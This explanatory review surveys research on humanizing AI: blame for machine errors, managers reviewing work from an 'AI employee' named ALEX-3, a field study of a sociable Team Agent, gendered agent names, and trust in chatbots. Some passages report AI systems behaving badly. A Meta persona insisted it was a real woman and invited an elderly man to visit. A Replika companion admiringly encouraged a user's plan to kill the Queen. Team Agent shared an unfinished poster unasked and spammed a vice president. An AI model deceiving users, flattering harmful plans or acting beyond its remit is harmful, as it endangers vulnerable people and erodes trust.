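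Users may feel more to blame for a machine's error if they could have caught it. *Moral reasoning in a digital age* (2024) describes studies based on a mushroom-picking game in which an AI misclassified mushrooms. How much people blamed each party depended on whether they thought it had a duty to prevent the mistake and could have done so. People who were able to recognize a wrong classification tended to blame themselves more. If this holds on a hospital ward, an experienced nurse who failed to notice that Rosa had brought the wrong medicine might feel worse than a new nurse would, while outsiders might blame both simply for being there.

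### Blame and liability

These studies don't establish who would have to pay compensation or face punishment. The students who blamed Robovie could not have recovered their $20 from it, because a robot has no money and a court can't order it to pay. Someone can also be legally responsible without doing anything most people would consider wrong.

Public blame and legal responsibility can influence each other. Elish writes mainly about public blame, but she points out that American regulations have for decades made the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating an aircraft, and courts have upheld this even as computers have taken over much of the flying. Similarly, under certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so if the handover then goes badly, only the pilot can officially have failed.

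Elish warns that people who blame themselves for an accident may not make a legal claim against the company whose product contributed to it. The bank worker who accepts more responsibility because the teammate was an AI could be in this position, especially if nobody has checked what the software did.

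## What changes when an AI agent is presented as a named colleague?

Most managers seem to check an AI agent's work about as well when it is presented as a named colleague as when it is presented as a tool. The main experiment on this found that managers checked the colleague's work less well only if their companies already put AI agents on their organization charts. These managers were a small part of the sample, but many news reports applied the result to all managers.

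An AI agent is a system that takes actions to complete multi-step tasks, rather than only answering questions. An agent in a finance department might read an invoice, match it to an order and ask the supplier for a missing document.

### Agents on the organization chart

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance for *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (2026). Of these managers, 31% said their company's leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their company listed AI agents on its organization chart or on a chart of who does which work. An executive at a logistics company described one agent as "technically an equivalent peer on your team", with a job description and performance targets. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, Krass reports that another manager's company has an agent called Kevin, and that when something goes wrong, people there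 ask why Kevin made a mistake.

In 2024, the software company Lattice announced that it would onboard, train and manage AI "employees", but it dropped part of the plan after criticism (Rogelberg, 2026, *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*). Krass also describes HurumoAI, a half-joking company whose only human is the journalist Evan Ratliff. His AI cofounders, Kyle Law and Megan Flores, have their own email addresses.

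The 23% figure can't be taken as the share of all companies that do this, because Wiles and colleagues recruited managers through a network of business experts. Many of them worked for very large companies, which have more charts on which an agent could appear. Companies that list an agent may also still think of AI as a tool. Among managers whose companies listed agents, 76% said the company presented AI as a tool and 51% said it presented AI as a teammate, so many must have heard both.

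Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, who worked on the same research, say that leaders hope humanizing AI will make it feel less foreign to staff or show investors that the company is ambitious. Fuller (2026), in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, gives a more practical argument for treating agents like employees, recommending that they have defined roles, clear limits and regular evaluations. But a company could do all of that for an agent called "invoice processor", so this isn't much of an argument for giving an agent a human name.

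### ALEX-3 and the faulty documents

About a week after the survey, Wiles and colleagues gave the managers 20 minutes to review up to five documents with deliberate errors. HR managers reviewed job descriptions and finance managers reviewed budgets. The researchers randomly assigned each manager to one of three introductions. The first said the manager had produced the drafts with an AI tool. The second said they came from ALEX-3, "your AI employee", and the third said they came from a human employee called Alex. The documents were the same in all three groups. Of the 1,261 managers, 857 took part, and the analysis covers the 813 who passed an attention check.

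The researchers scored each manager's accuracy with F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged passages that contained errors. Recall is the share of all errors that the manager flagged.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the documents contain 20 errors and a manager flags 10 passages, 7 of them correctly. Precision is 0.70 (7 of 10 flags), recall is 0.35 (7 of 20 errors) and F1 is about 0.47. The managers in the experiment did about this well on average, so they missed more than half of the errors no matter who they were told had written the drafts.

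Managers could also ask for someone else to review the documents. Almost all of them did when there was no penalty for asking, so the researchers asked again with a reward at stake. Managers who requested a review gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. Managers also divided 100 points of accountability for the documents between themselves, their team, the AI system and the company's leaders.

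The table shows how much the ALEX-3 introduction changed each result compared with the AI tool introduction. The figures in brackets are the averages for managers who read about the tool.

| | All managers | Company doesn't list agents | Company lists agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (F1) | −0.004 (0.48) | +0.015 (0.49) | −0.069 (0.44) |
| Requested a review, with tickets at stake | +3 points (46%) | −3 points (45%) | +22 points (50%) |
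| Accountability given to themselves | −2 points (59%) | +1 point (62%) | −9 points (51%) |
| Accountability given to the AI | +3 points (14%) | +2 points (12%) | +8 points (19%) |

Across all managers, the ALEX-3 introduction had no statistically significant effect on any of the main outcomes. This null result is fairly informative because the groups were large. Judging by the paper's margins of error, the introduction probably did not change the average share of errors that managers caught by more than about 4 percentage points in either direction.

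Introducing the AI as ALEX-3 made managers more comfortable with the idea of managing an AI employee. About 69% of those who read about ALEX-3 said they would be comfortable with it, compared with about 58% of those who read about the tool. This gives some support to the idea that humanizing AI makes it feel less foreign. The introduction didn't make managers any keener to adopt AI at work, but about nine in ten wanted to anyway, so there was little room for an increase.

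### Managers who already had AI colleagues

Managers whose companies listed AI agents responded differently. When they read about ALEX-3 rather than a tool, their accuracy was about 16% lower, they asked for more reviews, and they took less of the accountability themselves. Wiles and colleagues think that an introduction like this affects managers only when it is believable. Managers may take "your AI employee" literally if they already have an agent like Kevin on the team, but as a figure of speech if they have never seen software on an organization chart.

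This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is uncertain. If the 813 managers' companies listed agents on their charts as often as those in the survey, only about 190 managers worked at such companies, or a little over 60 per introduction. The introduction lowered accuracy by 0.084 more at these companies than at the others, but the true difference could plausibly be from about 0.01 to 0.16. The rise in requests for review has the strongest statistical support, with a p-value of about 0.004. The shifts in accountability are statistically significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5% level.

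The researchers also couldn't randomly assign managers to companies. Managers whose companies listed agents were more likely to work for very large firms, and they used AI more. Wiles and colleagues checked whether daily AI use, working in the technology industry or company size produced the same pattern, and none did. They don't report a similar check for seniority, although 43% of the managers at companies with listed agents were below director level, compared with 30% at the others. Junior managers may be more used to passing work on for approval.

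It's unclear whether the researchers planned to analyze these managers separately. This matters because a team that tries many ways of dividing its sample will probably find an effect in one of them by chance. The experiment's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists the three introductions and outcomes such as error detection and requests for review, but it doesn't mention organization charts or who managers hold accountable. Both could be in the detailed analysis plan, which isn't public. The researchers did ask about organization charts in the survey before the experiment began, so they didn't invent the question after seeing the results.

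At companies that listed agents, managers who read about Alex, the human employee, were slightly more accurate than those who read about a tool, and asked for fewer reviews. These estimates are rough, but they make it less likely that managers relax whenever a subordinate has done the work. Wiles and colleagues also report an analysis with the human employee as the baseline, but it adds little because it uses the same statistical model and gives the same figures for the effect of listing agents.

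### Were managers passing the buck?

Kropp told Rogelberg that managers who asked for another review were "passing the buck" and making work for somebody else. Human Resources Director's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* similarly quotes Wiles as saying that managers feel the work is "already not my job" and so leave the checking to others.

But under the rules of the experiment, asking for a review was usually the right choice. At companies that listed agents, managers caught about 37% of the errors when they read about a tool and about 30% when they read about ALEX-3, so most would have gained tickets by asking. Wiles and colleagues found that managers at these companies made the right choice, given how many errors they had actually caught, about 17 percentage points more often when they read about ALEX-3 than when they read about a tool.

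Part of this improvement came from worse checking, since managers who catch fewer errors have more reason to ask for help. Still, a manager who checks badly is less dangerous when they ask for a second opinion than when they just sign. Whether the company ends up worse off depends on the second reviewer's skill and the cost of their time, neither of which the experiment measured.

### What the introduction changed besides the name

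The experiment can't show that the name ALEX-3 had any effect, because the introduction changed several other things too. Finance managers who read about the tool were told that they had used it themselves and had started only recently. Those who read about ALEX-3 were told that it had drafted the documents, had joined their team six months ago, reported directly to them, appeared on the organization chart and worked "like your other team members".

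Some of these details give managers a sensible reason to behave differently. People should probably check a new tool more carefully than an assistant that has done the same job for six months without problems. It is also natural to feel more accountable for a draft you made with a tool than for one you were given. A company that gave its software a friendly name but changed nothing else might see none of these effects.

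ALEX-3 isn't a very humanlike name, since the number makes it sound like a product, and it differs from the human's name, Alex. A better test would compare ALEX-3 with an unnamed "AI employee" with the same tenure and the same place on the chart. The experiment with the investment program called Charles is stronger evidence about names because it changed only the name, although it measured what customers thought rather than how carefully anyone checked.

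About 76% of managers who read about the AI tool could later say correctly who had drafted the documents, compared with about 89% of those who read about ALEX-3, so the AI employee was evidently more memorable. The rest had forgotten or misunderstood how the AI was introduced, which was the only thing the experiment varied. Their mistakes may have made the effects look smaller than they would be for a manager who deals with the same agent every day.

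### How 16% for some became 18% for everyone

Many readers will know this research from a Harvard Business Review article by members of the team. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, a summary by BCG, the consulting firm where several of them work, attributes the results to "more than 1,200 managers". It says that managers found 18% fewer errors when AI was framed as an employee, and that the accountability they assigned to the individual fell by 9 points while the accountability they assigned to the AI rose by 8. It doesn't mention that these effects appeared only at companies that already listed agents. The 1,200 figure refers to the survey, and the experiment's results come from 813 managers.

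The 18% probably refers to the same small group. In the March paper, the share of errors that these managers caught fell by 0.071 from 0.37, or about 19%. The 16% in the paper's summary is the fall in F1. Across all managers, the share of errors caught fell by about 1%, and the margins of error make an average fall of 18% very unlikely.

Other reports repeated the general version of the finding. O'Donnell (2026) wrote in *AI agents are not your "coworkers"*, published in MIT Technology Review, that people caught 18% fewer errors and were 44% more likely to pass questionable work to a manager. He concluded that the name matters "a lot". That is doubtful, because most managers showed no effect and the experiment didn't isolate the name. Confluence (2026), a newsletter on AI and leadership, also wrote that managers miss more errors when AI agents are framed as employees, and advised readers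 to "leave the org charts alone".

Rogelberg adds in Fortune that managers who read about the AI employee were 7% more worried about losing their jobs and had 10% less trust in how their company would use AI. In the March paper, introducing the AI as an employee had no detectable effect on worries about job security. The survey found more worry and less trust among managers whose leaders presented AI as a teammate, but this is only a correlation. Leaders who talk about AI as a colleague may also be the ones who plan to replace staff with it, which would justify the managers' worry.

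Krass and Human Resources Director both report that the effects appeared only at companies with agents on their charts. Human Resources Director covers a later version of the paper, from July 2026, whose subtitle has "Delegation and Oversight" instead of "Oversight and Accountability", and reports that the main result hadn't changed. Error detection was about 16% lower among managers with agents on their charts, and the label made hardly any difference for most other managers.

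Even these more careful accounts describe managers as most thorough when they thought a human had done the work. The March paper doesn't support this for managers in general, whose accuracy was almost the same in all three groups. Managers who thought the work was a human employee's were the most accurate only at companies that listed agents.

### Five months with Team Agent

Managers in this experiment spent 20 minutes with documents from an agent they never interacted with. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) studied people who had worked with a real one. Over five months, more than 20 teams at a large technology company used an AI agent that the researchers call Team Agent. It had its own account, joined group chats, scheduled meetings, reported software bugs and could act without being asked. Its developers had instructed it to be friendly and sociable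 so that people would treat it as a teammate. The researchers interviewed 17 users from 11 teams.

The users disagreed about what the agent was. One team gave it a name and female pronouns and talked about its "soul". A member of that team trusted the agent more because of its social personality. Another user said, "My teammates are humans, Team Agent is not a human." A third had never imagined the agent would try to be a friend, and thought even a human assistant wouldn't send so many emojis.

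The same kind of behaviour could impress one person and alarm another. When an engineering lead told the agent in a large group chat to stop talking, it messaged the lead privately to ask for such feedback in private in future. One user who saw the message concluded, "It has a feeling." But when the agent privately objected to the tone of a colleague's sarcastic joke, another user was "freaked" out. A tactful colleague might have sent either message, so the users disagreed partly about whether a machine should behave like a colleague at all.

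Many of the complaints were about the agent's actions rather than its personality. It left a batch of mistaken comments on a team's documents, which took up many developers' time the next morning. It tagged a vice president in 16 separate bug reports. It also shared a link to an unfinished poster that its owner wasn't ready to show anybody. A human colleague who did these things would be unpopular too, and a tool with no name or emojis would have caused just as much trouble. As in the studies of factory robots, a machine's performance can matter more to people than its presentation.

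Calling the agent a teammate also didn't make people as patient with it as they are with human teammates. One user said that colleagues will take time to explain things to a junior colleague but expect an agent to be useful straight away. Others called it a "talkative intern" or a "failing apprentice". People were still thinking of the agent in human terms, but this hardly made them more likely to defer to it. Some disliked getting instructions from it, and one said they felt "babysat".

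The managers with ALEX-3, by contrast, seem to have handed over some of their responsibility. This may be because Team Agent's users could see it making mistakes, while the managers learned only that ALEX-3 had been on the team for six months. If so, the effect of a job title might wear off as people get to know an unreliable agent, but last longer with one that is usually right.

We can't test this idea with 17 interviews. Eleven of the 17 people interviewed were software engineers, who probably know more than most people about how such systems work, and the researchers deliberately chose people with both good and bad opinions of the agent. The agent's developers are also among the authors, although separate researchers ran the interviews and did not show them the raw answers. Most importantly, every team had the friendly version. The team that named its agent may have trusted it more because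 of the name, or may have named it because they already liked it, as bomb-disposal teams often seem to have done with their robots.

A field experiment could separate these possibilities by giving some teams a named agent and others the same agent without a name. *Creating AI Coworkers* (Cullen and Perez-Truglia, 2026) describes an ongoing experiment at a large consulting firm in which employees train "AI coworkers" on their own knowledge. The firm is randomizing whether employees get credit for the agents they create and whether it combines similar agents, so the results may show what makes people willing to build an AI coworker, but not whether calling it a coworker changes how they treat it.

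### Johan and Johanna

A personal name usually also gives an agent a gender, and people may then treat the agent as they treat men or women. Researchers at the University of Limerick tested this by having people work in a virtual office with two humanlike agents, Johan, who had male characteristics, and Johanna, the female version (iefimerida.gr, *Οι έμφυλες προκαταλήψεις στην εργασία μεταφέρονται και στην Tεχνητή Nοημοσύνη*, 2026). People paid Johanna less than Johan for identical work (Tilo, *Female AI agents would get paid less than male ones, study finds*, 2026). The gap was 10.25%, according to Hill's *Female AI Agents Got Paid Less According To New Study* (2026).

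Software doesn't need a salary, so the pay gap matters mainly as a sign of how people value the work. If they think less of a report because Johanna wrote it, they might also check it more, use it less or give the agent easier tasks. But the pay gap alone doesn't show that people trust the agent less or would do any of these things.

The headline of The Irish Times' *Female-looking AI agents were paid less than male ones in virtual office* (2026) indicates that the agents differed in appearance as well as name. Their appearance may have mattered more than the name "Johanna". Comparing the two agents also can't show whether either did better or worse than an agent with no name or gender.

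*Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (Han, Cui and Yasseri, 2026) gives a reason to suspect that an AI agent's appearance affects how people judge it. The paper reports two preregistered experiments with 2,505 people in total. Participants worked together online to identify a robber in a visual puzzle. An AI manager then appeared to choose the best player, who won a bonus, but the choice was random. Participants afterwards rated the manager on qualities such as fairness, competence and trustworthiness.

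In the first experiment, 1,157 people read a short description of the manager that used "she", "he" or neither, and presented the manager as either confident or hesitant. The manager's gender did not significantly affect any of the ratings. The ratings depended most on whether the manager had picked the participant. Participants who weren't picked also rated the manager higher when the description was confident, but this made little difference to those who were picked.

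In the second experiment, participants saw a computer-generated face instead of a description. This time the manager's gender did affect ratings, but in the opposite direction from the Limerick study. People rated managers with feminine faces as more competent and trustworthy than those with masculine faces, especially when the manager had picked them. After an unfavourable decision, the difference largely disappeared.

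A pronoun alone had no detectable effect, but a face did. Han and colleagues didn't give the managers names, but a name on a screen is probably closer to a pronoun than to a face. An agent called Johanna that exists only as text might attract less bias than one with a woman's face. The comparison isn't perfect, because the two experiments also presented competence differently. The text explicitly described how capable the manager was, which may have given people less reason to rely on stereotypes.

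That could also explain why an earlier study by two of the same researchers got a different result. *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers* (Cui and Yasseri, 2025) used the same kind of game and found that people could judge a female AI manager more harshly than a male one after losing out.

The agents' roles may account for some of the disagreement with Limerick. Participants set the pay of Johan and Johanna, who were assistants, while the AI managers had power over the participants' pay. People may undervalue a woman's work as an assistant and still be pleased with a woman who has just given them a bonus. Also, one study measured money and the other measured opinions. These differences make it hard to predict how a gendered name will affect people's responses to a particular agent, and a company that calls its software Johanna can't assume that the name will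 be neutral.

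## What changes when people treat a chatbot as an individual?

Treating a chatbot as an individual seems to make people talk to it more, but in most experiments it does little to increase their trust in it. In a few documented cases, people have done drastic things with a chatbot's encouragement. These cases show that a chatbot can matter a great deal to someone who is ill or confused, but not how often this happens.

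The chatbots in this section run on large language models, AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text and write new replies. Some are general assistants, such as ChatGPT, and others, such as Replika, are companions people use for friendship or romance.

### Intelligence, consciousness and advice

People who think a chatbot is intelligent take its advice more often, but people who think it is conscious don't. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked 410 American adults 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, participants saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. These choices came from people who had done the task earlier. Participants also rated from 1 to 100 how conscious ChatGPT was and how capable it was of 20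 mental states, such as planning and fear.

When the advice contradicted them, participants switched 58% of the time. Their accuracy barely changed, from 62.7% before the advice to 63.1% after it. Each question had two possible answers and the advice was about as accurate as the participants, so it was right in about half of the disagreements.

The ratings formed two groups much like the ones Gray and colleagues found. On average, people rated ChatGPT 59 out of 100 for intelligence but 12 for experience, such as feeling happiness or fear. Among people who thought it felt almost nothing, those who rated its intelligence ten points higher took its advice about three percentage points more often. People who rated it higher for experience took its advice slightly less often.

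The correlation between believing that ChatGPT was conscious and taking its advice was −0.10, so close to zero that there may be no real relationship. The researchers could be fairly confident that the correlation wasn't positive, because their data were about 50 times more likely if there was no correlation than if there was a positive one.

People who thought ChatGPT was more conscious said they trusted its advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they didn't follow it more, so a survey alone would have given the wrong impression of their behavior.

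These results help explain the driving study with Iris, in which most questions about the car's mind were about its abilities. Colombatto and colleagues measured beliefs about a chatbot's abilities and feelings separately, and only belief in its abilities was associated with more reliance. However, they didn't change those beliefs, so they can't show that thinking a chatbot is intelligent causes people to follow it. People who already like AI might both rate it as smarter and take its advice more readily.

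The task was also factual, so an adviser's feelings had no obvious use. Someone who wants advice about a divorce might prefer an adviser that seems to have feelings. Few participants thought ChatGPT was very conscious. The median rating was 6 out of 100, and 43% chose the lowest possible score, so the study provides little evidence about the behavior of people who firmly believe ChatGPT is conscious. People who used companion apps more often rated ChatGPT as more conscious, but they also took its advice less.

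How many people say a chatbot is conscious depends a lot on the question. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey in ten countries in which 75% of people rated a chatbot as at least somewhat conscious after talking to it for about four minutes. But when the researchers asked them to describe in their own words what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. Far more mentioned how the conversation flowed (32%), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24%) and how fast it replied (23%).

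Many of them may have meant only that the chatbot acted as if it were conscious. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) allows for this by asking separately how conscious AI assistants seem and whether they really are conscious.

### A voice and the word "I"

Giving a chatbot a voice makes people think its answers are more accurate, but doesn't make them rate the chatbot as more trustworthy overall. In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024), 2,165 American adults put 20 prepared questions about health, careers, medications, travel and cooking to a simulated language model. Everyone got the same answers, but half of them only read the answers, while the other half also heard them in a synthetic female voice. Within each half, some answers began "Here's what I found" and others "Here's what the system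 found".

The voice made the system seem more humanlike, though by less than one point on a 25-point questionnaire. The voice also led people to rate the answers as more accurate. But neither the voice nor the word "I" had a significant overall effect on how trustworthy the system seemed or on whether people said they would check its answers elsewhere.

Using "I" didn't make the system seem more humanlike either. When the system used "I", people thought its answers about medications were more accurate and its answers about careers were less accurate. Nobody has a good explanation for this pattern, and it may not replicate.

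In Cohn and colleagues' experiment, people who found the system more humanlike also found it much more trustworthy. But making it more humanlike by adding a voice didn't detectably change how trustworthy people found it overall. With only a survey, the researchers might have mistaken the correlation for evidence that making a chatbot more humanlike would make people trust it. One reason for the correlation is that the questionnaire on humanlikeness included a question about competence, and people trust a system more when they think it is competent.

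Age may matter too. The later study *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found that among 1,530 Americans, those aged 18 to 26 anthropomorphized a similar system less than older generations did. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also found that younger adults saw their chatbot as less humanlike, with ratings rising until about age 50 and then falling.

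### More conversation, but not more trust

In an experiment, humanlike design made people talk more to a chatbot but did not make them trust it more. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States chat with GPT-4o for a few minutes in their own language, mostly about everyday topics such as food. All the participants knew they were talking to an AI.

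The researchers varied two sets of features. With the first set, the chatbot had a human emoji and a name (Alex or a local equivalent), wrote informally, and varied its speed and reply length. Without these features, it had a robot emoji and a steady, neutral manner. The second set was social: the chatbot either was warm and empathetic and asked follow-up questions, or kept to the facts.

Giving the chatbot both sets of features raised ratings of how humanlike it was by 0.39 on a five-point scale. Either set alone raised them by about half as much. The features, alone or together, did not make the chatbot seem significantly more intelligent, competent or conscious.

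To measure trust, the researchers had people decide how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot in a game with a real reward. People entrusted almost the same number to the most and least humanlike versions (d = 0.002). With about 600 people in each group, the researchers could rule out even a small average effect of 0.2. But people sent more messages to the most humanlike version (d = 0.25). That version also wrote more, although nobody had told it to, so each side may have encouraged the other to keep talking.

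This null result is much stronger evidence than those from the Charlie and NAO studies, where the descriptions didn't make the robots seem more human. Here people saw the chatbot as more human but didn't trust it more, perhaps because they didn't think it was any more capable. That explanation would fit the results from Colombatto and colleagues.

The averages may hide differences between countries. In Brazil, the humanlike features raised engagement and self-reported trust. In Japan, the version with a name and an informal manner but no added warmth lowered trust and made people less inclined to use AI again or see it as a friend. The researchers suggest that Japanese users may be quicker to notice when a machine's friendliness is fake. But each version had only about 100 users per country, and the researchers made many comparisons, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

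The experiment also left out some of the things people worry about most. The conversations were short and on safe topics, and the researchers had instructed the chatbot not to claim that it was human or had a body or emotions. Four-minute conversations about cooking can't rule out that some people will come to depend on a companion chatbot after months of use. Such dependence might even start with people talking to the chatbot more.

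### Does naming a chatbot make people take its advice?

The name Alex was only one of several features in that experiment. *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study by Erik Hermann and Max Alberhasky that comes much closer to isolating the effect of a name. The researchers asked 298 people in romantic relationships to imagine inheriting $10,000 and having to choose between a risky investment fund and a safer one. Each person was then advised to switch to the other fund, either by their partner, by an unnamed robo-advisor (a program that gives investment advice) or by a robo-advisor called Alex.

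People were more willing to follow a program named Alex than an unnamed one. They seemed to feel more strongly that Alex cared about them, and this affected their willingness more than how competent they thought it was. This is surprising because a name is no evidence that a program cares.

The study also found no significant difference between Alex and people's own partners, but this is weaker evidence than Dolan's headline suggests. Each group had only about 100 people, so the study could easily have missed a small or even medium difference. The money and the partner's advice were also imaginary. People might be less willing to ignore their real partner when discussing their real savings.

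In an earlier experiment, people were instead less likely to follow a robo-adviser when it had a name, according to *Don't name your robo-adviser*, a summary of research by Hodge and colleagues (2020). A second experiment suggested that the difficulty of the task mattered. With a simple decision, such as whether to rebalance a portfolio, people followed the named adviser more. Hermann and Alberhasky's participants also faced a simple decision, between two funds, so the studies may not conflict. But this explanation was made after the results were known, and a proper test would vary both the name and the difficulty in the same experiment.

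Other research is just as mixed. Back, Morana and Spann contrast the finding by Hodge and colleagues with another study in which social features raised trust in a robo-advisor. A review, *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, found that in experiments, humanlike qualities often had no effect on trust, or had one only under certain conditions. In the study by Srinivasan and Abi, when an investment program made a costly mistake, people thought worse of the company if the program was called Charles. A name might therefore help a company sell advice but do more harm to its reputation when the advice turns out to be bad.

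A humanlike adviser may more easily reassure people who know little about a subject. Reani, He and Bao (2026), in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, tested several versions of a financial chatbot on 1,256 people. Participants with little financial knowledge who found the chatbot more humanlike trusted its competence more and so saw less risk in its advice. Participants with more knowledge who found it more humanlike saw more risk.

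This is worrying because the people who were reassured are the ones least able to spot bad advice. Reani and colleagues chose which version each person saw, but their analysis starts from how humanlike people *felt* it was. They have a good reason for this, since two people can react very differently to the same design, but it makes the result a correlation, with the same weakness as the one in Cohn's experiment. Someone who was impressed by the advice might have rated the chatbot as both more human and less risky.

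A chatbot's persona may matter more than its name. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that people attribute different mental capacities to a language model when it is called a companion. Human metaphors alone may not have this effect. In *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models*, Stone (2025) had 529 people read news stories that described language models in either human or computational terms, and the wording made no difference to how they perceived the models' minds. The companion description may have had more effect because people can imagine having a relationship with a companion.

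A chatbot's persona can also affect whether people check what it tells them. *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust* (Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem, 2026) compared two health chatbots that differed in warmth and formality. In this small experiment with 57 people, the persona seemed to influence how often people used the pages the chatbot cited. Clicking on a source is a better sign of healthy caution than a questionnaire about trust, so the experiment is worth repeating with more people.

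A chatbot's persona can easily be overdone. In *CompanionSim* (2026), Americans rated chatbots less likable and trustworthy when the chatbots made claims about their relationship with the user. Reminders that the chatbot was an AI also lowered its likability and people's trust in its competence. People seem to dislike it when a chatbot brings up its relationship to them, whether it claims to be a friend or insists that it is only a machine. But the conversations were synthetic, and someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year might be delighted to hear it say that it values their friendship.

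### How chatbots differ from earlier robots

A chatbot can take part in a relationship in ways that earlier robots couldn't. Soldiers grew fond of bomb-disposal robots that never spoke to them, so they had to imagine the robots' side of the friendship. A companion chatbot can ask how a job interview went, use a pet name and write that it missed the user.

Memory makes this more convincing. Many chatbots now store facts about a user or refer to earlier conversations, which gives the user evidence of something like a shared past. Darling and her colleagues, by contrast, wrote Frank's past as a single paragraph that was the same for everyone who read it.

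Chatbots can also ask for things in their own words. Researchers scripted Nao's plea not to be switched off, but a chatbot can write a different plea for each user and answer their objections. It can also make a request that nobody at the company planned or has seen.

These abilities make it easier to think of the chatbot as a separate individual. The psychologist Fanny Lalot and her colleagues found that people attribute qualities such as competence and integrity "to the AI directly, not just to the company behind it", according to the University of Basel's *Conversing with chatbots*. In obedience experiments with robots, it was hard to tell whether people were obeying the machine or the researchers who ran it, but chatbot users are usually at home with no researcher present.

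It is still hard to tell how serious people are when they talk about a chatbot as a person. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* suggests that some of this talk is harmless fun or role-play, but that a significant number of users may mean it. People's actions are better evidence than their words, which is one reason to look closely at cases where they acted.

### A man who set out to meet "Big sis Billie"

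In March 2025, Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man in New Jersey, set off for New York to meet "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot persona that he had been chatting with on Facebook Messenger and believed was a real woman. He fell in the dark on his way to the train, injured his head and neck, and died three days later. Reuters reported the case in August 2025, based on interviews with his family and a transcript of the chat.

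Billie sent Wongbandue flirtatious messages, repeatedly assured him that Billie was real, invited him to visit and gave him an address. The chat opened with a notice that an AI generated the messages, but Billie's first few messages pushed the notice off the screen.

Wongbandue had suffered a stroke years earlier, and his family said his mind had been declining. He had recently got lost walking in his own neighbourhood. His wife and daughter tried to talk him out of the trip. He died from a fall that could have happened on another errand, but he wouldn't have been hurrying to that train if the chatbot hadn't invited him.

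Wongbandue's case is good evidence that a chatbot's invitation can get somebody to leave home, because the transcript records the invitation and he acted on it. It is weaker evidence about anthropomorphism, because he may never have believed that a machine had a mind. He seems to have believed that there was a real woman in New York. This is closer to being deceived by a person with a false identity than to naming a robot or feeling sorry for one.

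People respond differently when they know they are dealing with a machine. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) ran a field experiment with 11,000 truck drivers in China and found that telling drivers they were talking to a chatbot reduced response rates by about 11%. The drop was modest, but most drivers had no reason to care who was offering them a load, while someone preparing to travel to meet a woman they know only through chat cares a great deal whether she is real.

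The case also shows a gap in the experiments. For ethical reasons, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had to tell their chatbot not to pretend to be human, so their results don't show what happens when a chatbot insists that it is.

### Chail and "Sarai"

On Christmas Day 2021, 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail got into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told a police officer he was there to kill the Queen. He later pleaded guilty to charges including an offence under the Treason Act. In October 2023, a judge sentenced him to nine years, to begin in a psychiatric hospital.

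Earlier that December, Chail had created a companion called Sarai on Replika. He exchanged thousands of messages with it, many of them sexual. When he told Sarai that he was an assassin and described his plan, its replies were admiring and encouraged him to think he could succeed.

Chail was psychotic by the time he reached the castle. He thought of Sarai as an angel and believed they would be together after his death. He also wanted revenge for the 1919 massacre of Indians by British troops at Amritsar, and his ideas drew on *Star Wars*. The judge, Mr Justice Hilliard, found that Chail had homicidal thoughts, and acted on them, before he became psychotic. Earlier in 2021, he had applied to join the Ministry of Defence Police, hoping to get close to the royal family.

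Sarai therefore probably didn't give him the idea. It may have strengthened his resolve, whereas a friend might have argued with him or called the police. But nobody can say whether he would have gone to Windsor without it. Somebody with such a plan may look for encouragement and stop talking to anyone who doesn't provide it, and a companion chatbot that tends to agree with its user is likely to provide it.

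Chail's belief that Sarai was an angel is an extreme form of anthropomorphism, but his illness could have caused both the belief and the attack. His case therefore doesn't show that people who see a mind in a chatbot are more likely to do what it encourages. In the study by Colombatto and colleagues, people who thought ChatGPT was more conscious were no more likely to take its advice. But that study was about national populations, and its participants were presumably in much better health than Chail.

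### The protests over GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT without warning. Many users were upset, and some wrote that they had lost a friend or a partner. Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers. It withdrew the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice, and users protested again.

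A very large number of people used GPT-4o, and many had given their own version of it a name and a personality, so this case has no single named character. Users protested by posting complaints, signing petitions and cancelling subscriptions, apparently without GPT-4o asking them to. Their response was more like a team mourning its robot than like obedience, except that they were trying to get their chatbot back.

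Some protesters preferred GPT-4o's writing or had built their work around it. Others disliked GPT-5, which had technical problems on its first day, or objected to losing something they paid for, so the number of protesters doesn't show how many people loved the chatbot. But annoyance can't explain all of the protest. MIT Technology Review interviewed women who considered GPT-4o a romantic partner. Some of these women also had human partners, so attachment to a chatbot isn't always a substitute for human company.

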